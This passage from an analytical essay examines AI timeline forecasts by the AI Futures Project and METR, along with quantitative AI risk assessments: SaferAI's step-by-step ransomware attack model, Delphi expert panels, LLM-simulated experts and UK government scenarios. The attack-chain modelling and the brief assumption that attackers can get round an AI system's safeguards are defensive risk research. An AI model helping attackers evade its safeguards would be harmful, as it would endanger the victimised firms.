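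**Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete. The stage's length depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, how fast that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows progress.

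In the last stage, the intelligence explosion, AI improves itself without human help. Better research taste makes research more productive, which improves taste further, but good ideas also become harder to find. The forecasters summarise the net effect in a number, b, which is the time each doubling of AI's research speedup takes divided by the time the previous doubling took.

A small change in b greatly changes how long the doublings take. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months with b at 0.7, roughly the value in the April model, and 13 years with b at 1.2, the median in the December model. These figures include only improvements in taste, and growing computing power would shorten the 13 years. In 38 percent of the simulations, b was below 1, so each doubling came faster than the last.

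### What the forecasters measured and what they guessed

The AI Futures Project says openly that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

| Input | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Time horizons of existing AI systems | METR's tests |
| Future growth in computing power and staff | The forecasters' projections |
| Time horizon needed for an automated coder | Judgment |
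| Whether doublings of the horizon get faster | Judgment, mainly on theoretical grounds |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Judgment, guided by how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures |

The measured input isn't enough to calculate a date without the inputs based on judgment. Kokotajlo wondered whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years if each doubling takes four months.

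### How the runs become a date

The forecasters run a Monte Carlo simulation to get a distribution of dates. They give each uncertain input a range of values, some more likely than others. Each run draws one value for every input and calculates how coding, research taste and effective compute develop over time. One run might produce an automated coder in 2028 and another in 2041. The median is the date by which half the runs have produced an automated coder.

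The forecasters made some inputs vary together, unlike Bates, whose simulation of AI risk drew every answer independently. In runs where coding improves quickly, research taste tends to improve quickly too, so early dates for automated coding tend to come with fast takeoffs.

They then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. He also moved the date by which he was 90 percent sure it would arrive from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. He wrote that he didn't trust the model much, but that he trusted no other single method more.

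With median settings, the new model forecasts the superhuman coder for December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the version of the April model in which doublings get faster.

| Change from the April model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedup from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
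| Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

Most of the delay came from changes to the modelling, which the authors said had moved their views more than new evidence had. The forecast shifted by five years when they corrected their formulas, so it was never precise to the month, or even to the year.

### METR's simpler model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built an alternative to the AI Futures Model that has eight parameters instead of 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes the AI Futures Model as too sensitive to the time-horizon trend. One parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

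Kwa left time horizons out and estimated the share of research tasks that AI can do, f. People do the rest and set the pace, so their work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the tasks doubles the pace, and automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast. The growth of software efficiency, S, is then

S′ = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour and C is computing power, while α and ζ set how much each contributes. The last parameter, β, measures diminishing returns. If β is 0.5 and software has become ten times as efficient, the same research effort makes it grow at about a third of its earlier percentage rate. As software and computing power grow, f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 1 but never reaches it.

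The model gives a median of 2032 for 99 percent automation. The dates are most sensitive to β and to how much progress is needed to automate more tasks. Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results were fairly robust to simplification, and that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

Fewer parameters make a model easier to check, but Kwa's eight were also educated guesses, taken partly from other timeline models. The agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Kwa wanted to test the eight-parameter model on earlier years but thought this was probably impossible because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

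### Earlier dates in 2026

The December forecasts soon began to look slow. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, new measurements led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

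The table shows how each forecaster's own median moved. The April 2025 row is for the superhuman coder, and the other rows are for the automated coder.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

For August, the forecasters added two ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. One used the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, first explain it with a simple calculation. If u is today's uplift, and the excess over 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until uplift reaches 20 is

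doubling time × log₂[19/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The other rows below are new calculations using figures he considered.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Source of the uplift figure | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper figure from a METR experiment | 5 months | May 2029 |
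| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in an April survey of Anthropic staff | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 4 | The same survey | 3.6 months | June 2027 |

Both sources are biased. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their own speedup. In July, Kwa (2026) had noted that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. This result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. Still, an uplift of 2 for coding alone was cautious.

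### Were the three methods independent?

The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Lifland and colleagues called this "a somewhat encouraging sign about the robustness of our forecasts". Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had given basically the same answer "independently". He said he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce.

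The three methods are settings of the same model, so their results are not independent. They differ only in how they fix the level of capability at which coding becomes fully automatic. All three use the same projections of computing power and staff, and the same estimate of today's uplift to set AI's current effect on research. If that estimate is too low, all three dates will tend to be too late.

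Each method also needs a guess about the threshold for automated coding, measured in hours, revenue or uplift, and the same person made all three guesses. Someone who already expects automated coding in about 2028 may choose numbers that lead to that date without calculating anything. The authors admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased in this way, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before settling his inputs.

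The agreement does give some reassurance that the date doesn't depend on one odd feature of METR's tests. The check would be stronger if different people set the inputs for each method without seeing one another's numbers.

Kokotajlo drew on a fourth line of evidence, the pace of events compared with *AI 2027*.

### Grading the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February 2026, compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what had happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the pace of progress on each measure as a percentage of the predicted pace, and put the aggregate at about 65 percent. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By August, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent.

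The result depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The authors preferred the lower, less flattering figures, but they were grading their own predictions. For August, they also dropped some of the older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025.

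| Prediction for 2026 | The authors' assessment in August |
|---|---|
| Coding automation early in the year | Very accurate |
| Chinese models about six months behind the best American company | Basically right; one index put the gap at about four months |
| The Chinese government merges its country's AI projects | Had not happened |
| Strong protection against criminal hackers and insiders | The leading companies had not reached it |
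| AI becomes far more important to the public | Their largest error by the measure they had chosen |
| AI's speedup of AI research | Much further behind than the other measures |

The last row matters most to the timeline models because AI's effect on research drives everything after the first stage. Part of the shortfall arose because the authors had lowered their starting estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. They had no direct measurement for either date.

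If events continued at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027. In April, at 65 percent, the same method had given 2028. The check is simple and useful, but it assumes that a lag in benchmark scores and data centres will continue once AI does most of the research.

### METR's November report and the figure of 1.7

On 5 November 2026 METR published the result of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on an index of test scores since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps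 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The AI Futures forecasters needed only the part due to AI. An overall pace of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 over the old pace, and 80 percent of that is 0.72. Adding it back gives

1 + 0.80 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

This agrees with the 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The same sum with other plausible inputs gives a wide range of results.

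| Overall pace | Reason for using it | AI's share of the increase | Pace due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | METR's estimate from the index | 80% | 1.72 |
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 80% | 1.24 |
| 3.0 | High figure that would not surprise METR | 80% | 2.60 |
| 1.4 | Result when METR included all developers' models | 80% | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | METR's estimate, with a smaller share for AI | 50% | 1.45 |

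The sum also combines two periods, because the 1.9 is an average over the past year and METR's 80 percent refers to the end of that year. METR thought other causes had probably contributed more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

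A pace of 1.7 implies a much larger speedup for the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Software is only one source of progress, so it would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress through labour alone takes nine times the labour, since 9^0.5 is 3. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates an uplift of about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

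Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this overstates AI's contribution. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a company whose researchers work faster also has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Tripling progress through labour alone then takes 7.4 times as much labour, but 4.2 times is enough if the company also doubles its computing power for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, which would put the pace due to AI under 1.45.

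### Keeping only the runs that match

Less than three months before the November update, the probability of a pace of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had been under 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three forecasters'. Lifland and colleagues left the model and its inputs unchanged and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's figure. In the remaining runs, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

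If the model is sound, keeping only the runs that match new evidence is the right way to use that evidence. It works like a conditional probability, because the matching runs show what tends to follow when AI has already sped up progress 1.7-fold. But evidence that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 percent probability to one model, under which an outcome has a 4 percent chance, and 10 percent to a rival, under which it has a 40 percent chance. If the outcome occurs, the rival becomes slightly more likely to be right than the first model (0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040, compared with 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.036). Filtering the first model's runs doesn't account for this change.

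The rare runs are also unusual in AI's research taste, which in the median one already equals a median researcher's in September 2026. This helps to explain why a superhuman researcher follows so quickly. AI's taste may be that good by then. Halstead had cited preliminary tests in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But the METR figure doesn't establish it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that the speedup might come from coding, from better performance at research or from something else. The single figure of 1.7 therefore doesn't determine the date, and the filter weights the explanations by how common each was in the original simulation.

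The small sample is also a practical problem. Fewer than 40 of 1,000 runs would reach 1.7, so a few odd combinations of inputs could move the median. When Lifland and colleagues also required a pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates were later, because the runs that matched only the November figure had typically been accelerating even faster.

They looked for reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also used several simpler methods.

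| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered runs of the AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The simple methods support an earlier date than the August forecasts without relying on rare runs. But like the August methods, they overlap, because several use data from Anthropic and two depend on its employees' reports of their own productivity.

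### Errors in both directions

In 2025 titotal and other critics thought the forecasts were too fast, and the forecasters' corrections made them slower. The largest correction reduced AI's effect on research before coding is fully automated. METR's report put this effect at the far upper end of the corrected model's range in 2026. The forecasters estimate that a pace of 1.7 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August they had judged AI's speedup of research to be well behind it.

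The swing from well behind schedule to five months ahead, within three months, shows how little anyone knew about the quantity that matters most in these models. It doesn't vindicate the April model, which got its fast early speedups partly from a bug. A single outcome with a probability of under 4 percent also doesn't prove that the forecasters were overconfident, since people who make many forecasts will sometimes see one. It would be even weaker evidence of overconfidence if the true figure were 1.3 or 1.4.

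The model probably underestimated the speed of progress partly because its baseline was too low. In August it assumed that AI was gaining 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the yearly gain of Anthropic's models had risen from about 15 points to about 29, according to a METR chart reproduced in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The two indexes may not be strictly comparable, and METR found a smaller acceleration across all developers. The forecasters already knew in August that one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the long-term trend on Anthropic's index. They corrected for this when estimating how fast uplift was doubling, but still assumed 15 points a year in the model.

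Lifland added time to the model's dates in April 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 to allow for unknown mistakes. The first addition helped, and he said he was glad he had made it. The later ones moved his forecasts further from the dates that the evidence came to support. Unknown mistakes are a good reason to widen a range, but they justify a later median only if they tend to make forecasts too early. The two corrections went in opposite directions, so they give little evidence of such a tendency.

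The ranges were more defensible than the medians, because a date such as "February 2027" is much more exact than any of the inputs used to produce it. In August, Lifland's 80 percent range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's 43-year range is hard to plan around, but it is reasonable when one parameter can move the date by two decades.

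Others think the November update goes too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent and asks why forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph, when AI companies had been reporting faster progress for months. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the next step, arguing that METR's findings on how AI speeds up AI research don't show that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly match the top experts in every other field, where training data may be harder to collect.

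The next 13 months should settle whether the 2027 forecast was right, unless companies or governments intervene. The forecast assumes neither a pause nor a much slower pace of development, but its authors are calling for one or the other. If they persuade the companies, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast would have been right.

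## Expert panels and scenarios in AI risk assessment

Assessing AI risk requires estimating how much harm to expect and deciding which harms to guard against first, and a timeline forecast does neither. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten risk assessment techniques used in industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power. They "strongly recommended" Delphi to companies trying to build AGI and gave cross-impact analysis the mildest of their three ratings, "encouraged". They valued it because it accounts for interactions between events. They thought that event trees and fault trees, which trace an accident step by step, might be too simple on their own for catastrophic risks from AI.

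Koessler and Schuett assumed that the companies already used some of the ten techniques, but expected gaps. As an application of cross-impact analysis to AI, they cite a 2023 study by Kilian and colleagues, who used it to generate scenarios. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the companies' published safety frameworks typically set a threshold for what an AI system can do, and a safeguard to apply once tests show that a system has crossed it. The frameworks don't estimate how likely harm is.

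Murray and several of his co-authors work at SaferAI, a French non-profit. Their alternative is a chained model much like an event tree.

### One ransomware attack, step by step

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates an expected loss per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

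One model covers criminal groups of about ten people who attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copy the firm's data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The table gives the most likely values for attackers who get no real help from AI. The running products are new calculations.

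| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and preparing tools | 100% | 100% |
| Getting in | 60% | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 30% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 21% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 17.9% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 11.6% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 10.4% |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 90% | 9.4% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 8.0% |
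| Encrypting the systems | 80% | 6.4% |

Murray and colleagues estimate that there are ten such groups, that each makes 200 attempts a year, and that a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. The expected annual loss is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

The modellers worked out these baseline numbers from industry reports, court cases and their own assumptions, without a panel, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. They tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. The result is reassuring about that reviewer, but the test was very small.

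The modellers had to assume a lot to reach their estimate of ten groups. They started with about 700 partners of ransomware gangs and assumed that about a third were ten-person groups. They then multiplied by the shares that target firms of this size (40 percent), both steal and encrypt data (40 percent) and get in through software flaws (29 percent). This treats the three shares as unrelated. They gave a range of one to 40 groups.

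They considered three figures for the number of attempts a year. Ten people could manage about 150, records of past successes suggested 350, and a group that needed a ransom every month to stay motivated would have to make 400. They settled on 200. But the second and third figures assume that 10 percent of attempts succeed, while the model's success rate is 6.4 percent. At that rate, the two figures would be about 550 and 625.

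The lower figure may still be better. At 200 attempts, each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms. If everyone in the business earned as much per person, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. At 550 attempts, the same calculation gives about $1.7 billion. This check is useful because there is a reported total to compare against, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the model's estimated damage.

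### What each step assumes about the ones before

The modellers ask for the probability of each step given success at the previous step, and multiply the answers. They regard this as equivalent to conditioning on every earlier step, because the attack fails if any step fails. That is correct if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones. But the modellers also note that real attacks don't always follow the listed order, and that attackers may repeat a step.

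If the steps can succeed or fail separately, the problem from the earlier example of a careless or careful society returns. Suppose each of nine steps has a 0.80 probability of success against a careless firm and 0.20 against a careful one, and half of all firms are careless. The probability that all nine succeed is 6.7 percent, but conditioning each step only on the one before gives 0.50 × 0.68⁸, or 2.3 percent. An expert who pictures an attacker already deep inside the network would probably take all the earlier successes into account, which would remove the error. The model also limits the problem by specifying how well defended the firms are.

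A second assumption is that the factors in the main formula don't affect one another. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, an effect the model leaves out.

### From test scores to attacks

To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI links each factor to one of two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The modellers rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts what value the factor would have if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones. They repeat the question for five tasks to get a curve relating test performance to real-world risk.

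The link between a benchmark and the step being estimated is sometimes weak. BountyBench is a reasonable guide to whether AI can help someone break into a web application. The evidence on ransom payments comes from Cybench, although Murray and colleagues think the size of these payments probably has little to do with either benchmark. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online discussion of the models, one of the modellers called the reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation of the current approach". Some experts had complained that the task they were shown wasn't relevant to the step they had to estimate.

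The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a modified Delphi study of the ransomware model. The experts made estimates alone, discussed them in an online workshop facilitated by superforecasters, and then made final estimates alone. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Ten factors at five levels of difficulty required 50 estimates, or 200 numbers, per round.

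That count already reflects a shortcut. The modellers didn't ask how AI would change any probability that was 85 percent or higher without it, which excluded four steps of the ransomware attack. If AI made all four certain to succeed, the overall probability would rise from 6.4 to 10.9 percent. The shortcut therefore leaves out a relative increase of at most 71 percent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

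Some answers suggest that the task was hard. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline for attackers without AI and gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a good reason to give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts.

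### Claude as five cybersecurity experts

For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated AI's effect by simulating five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, in place of a human panel. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. The modellers used only one round because a second hadn't noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments.

On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from those of human experts by 6 percent on average and never by more than 15 percent. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying such estimates together makes the gap much larger. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70 percent lower, the total would be about 37 times lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were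 actually sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts made one clear mistake. They sometimes predicted that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, even though, according to the question, it could also solve the easier tasks.

Because human experts are scarce and expensive, participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered replacing or supplementing them with simulated experts. They found it promising that simulated estimates can correlate highly with human ones, but a high correlation can hide a large bias. If every simulated estimate were exactly 70 percent lower than the human one, the correlation would still be perfect. Results also vary between tasks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites a study in which simulated scenario ratings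 correlated only moderately with people's ratings and had a positive bias.

### A range from $9 million to $1.7 billion

SaferAI turns the estimates into a distribution by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's ranges. This keeps a pessimist's answers together, which Bates's simulation failed to do. The table gives the annual loss in the ransomware model, calculated from the simulated experts' estimates.

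| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most common value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest tasks in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first row is over a year old, so it no longer describes the best AI available. Its most common value is almost the same as the $102 million for attackers without AI, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the $102 million comes from multiplying single values, while the other figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution. The modellers measure AI's effect by comparing averages, which a few very high results can raise a lot.

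Averages cause a different problem in two of the nine models, large-company ransomware and state espionage, in which the AI of October 2025 appears to reduce the risk. The simulated experts partly explained this by saying that current tools would slow skilled attackers down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. SaferAI calculates the average of a quantity as

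(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

With a range of 0 to 100 and a most likely value of 10, the average is 23. If the range narrows to between 5 and 15, the average is 10. The estimated risk has more than halved, although the most likely value hasn't changed.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help set priorities by showing the direction and relative size of effects. The two odd results are a reason for caution even about direction. The models also assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't respond with AI of their own. A company can still use the chain to find out what its security team disagrees about. But halving any probability in the chain halves the loss, so to choose which step to defend, the company also needs to know which probability it can halve most cheaply.

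### Asking about the outcome directly

A commenter in the online discussion suspected that experts would do better if they estimated the outcome directly. Murray and colleagues accept that when an attack is split into small steps, experts may imagine different ways of carrying out each step, and their combined estimates may then not correspond to any real attack.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a survey published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, experts directly estimated the probability that at least one computer worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, then estimated it again assuming that a particular AI capability was widely available. Under that assumption, the median probability roughly tripled, and expected annual damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

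The tripling is a cross-impact in Roponen and Salo's sense. If an expert's first estimate of the worm risk already allowed for the chance that the capability would be available, the tripling implies that she gave the capability a probability of at most one in three. If she first judged the risk without considering the capability, the tripling doesn't limit that probability. Either way, the answer gives a company a reason to test for the capability, but the small sample and patchy evidence make it a weak basis for a precise estimate of the damage.

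### 272 experts and 24 risks

A government has to compare cyberattacks with other risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts considered 24 risks, including fraud, unemployment and the loss of control over AI. The study had three rounds, and Sackman's objection that experts may converge partly out of conformity applies to it too.

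For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments add no new AI safeguards and another in which they adopt pragmatic safeguards. They also rated who was most vulnerable and who was most responsible for acting.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if no new safeguards were adopted. It rated AI with dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5 percent. With safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. All 24 stayed above 5 percent.

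"Catastrophic" here could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. One Hurricane Katrina would count, if Carlsmith is right that a trillion dollars is about six Katrinas. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. As they describe the scale, severe losses also stop at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

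They warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10 percent line. The 95 percent interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, is narrow because the panel is large. It doesn't measure how far the panel as a whole might be from the truth.

None of the listed ratings covers how one risk would change the probability of another. Covering this for 24 risks would have taken 552 questions, one for each ordered pair. The omission matters because the risks are closely connected. Competition between developers, which the panel rated as severe on average as dangerous capabilities, does much of its harm by making other risks worse. Some risks also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

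A minister might reasonably want to know the chance of at least one catastrophe, but the panel's answers are consistent with very different figures. The chance would be 85 percent if the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10 percent, but it could be as low as 21.5 percent if the same few events lay behind all of them. The ranking is more useful than any total, as is the finding that experts expect moderate safeguards to help but to leave substantial risk.

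### Five futures without probabilities

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, describes five futures in which officials can test their policies. The scenarios deal with interactions but give no probabilities, and they are explicitly not predictions. They leave out any action by the British government so that a department can add its own policy and consider what would change.

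The office built an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The office then tested every outcome against every other and removed implausible or incoherent combinations. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative.

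With five uncertainties of two outcomes each, such a test involves only 40 pairs of outcomes, so it takes far less work than estimating probabilities. Like other pairwise methods, it can miss a conflict that arises only when three outcomes are combined, although experts reading the finished stories might notice it.

For 2026, the office made the effect on jobs a sixth uncertainty and scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. Slow Burn, for example, scores 1 for capability, adoption and job displacement, 3 for access to AI and for cooperation, and 4 for security. Six uncertainties with five levels each make 15,625 combinations and 375 pairs of outcomes. The office says it used the same methodology as before and calls the new futures internally coherent, but its account of the update mentions only research, workshops and peer review, not a new test of each pair.

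The set also reflects an assumption that more capable AI will generally be used more widely. The office acknowledges that laws, costs or public distrust could keep adoption low even if AI were very capable, but none of the five scenarios explores that future. A department that tested a policy only against these five could miss a problem that arises when adoption is low.

Two of the five scenarios have slow progress in AI, but this doesn't mean that slow progress has a 40 percent chance. The office excluded likelihoods from the scope of its work, yet its key findings include some. It expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated until 2030, while in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The office evidently considers that scenario less likely than some of the others, but it doesn't estimate how much less likely, so officials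 have no such figure when deciding how much to spend on preparing for it.
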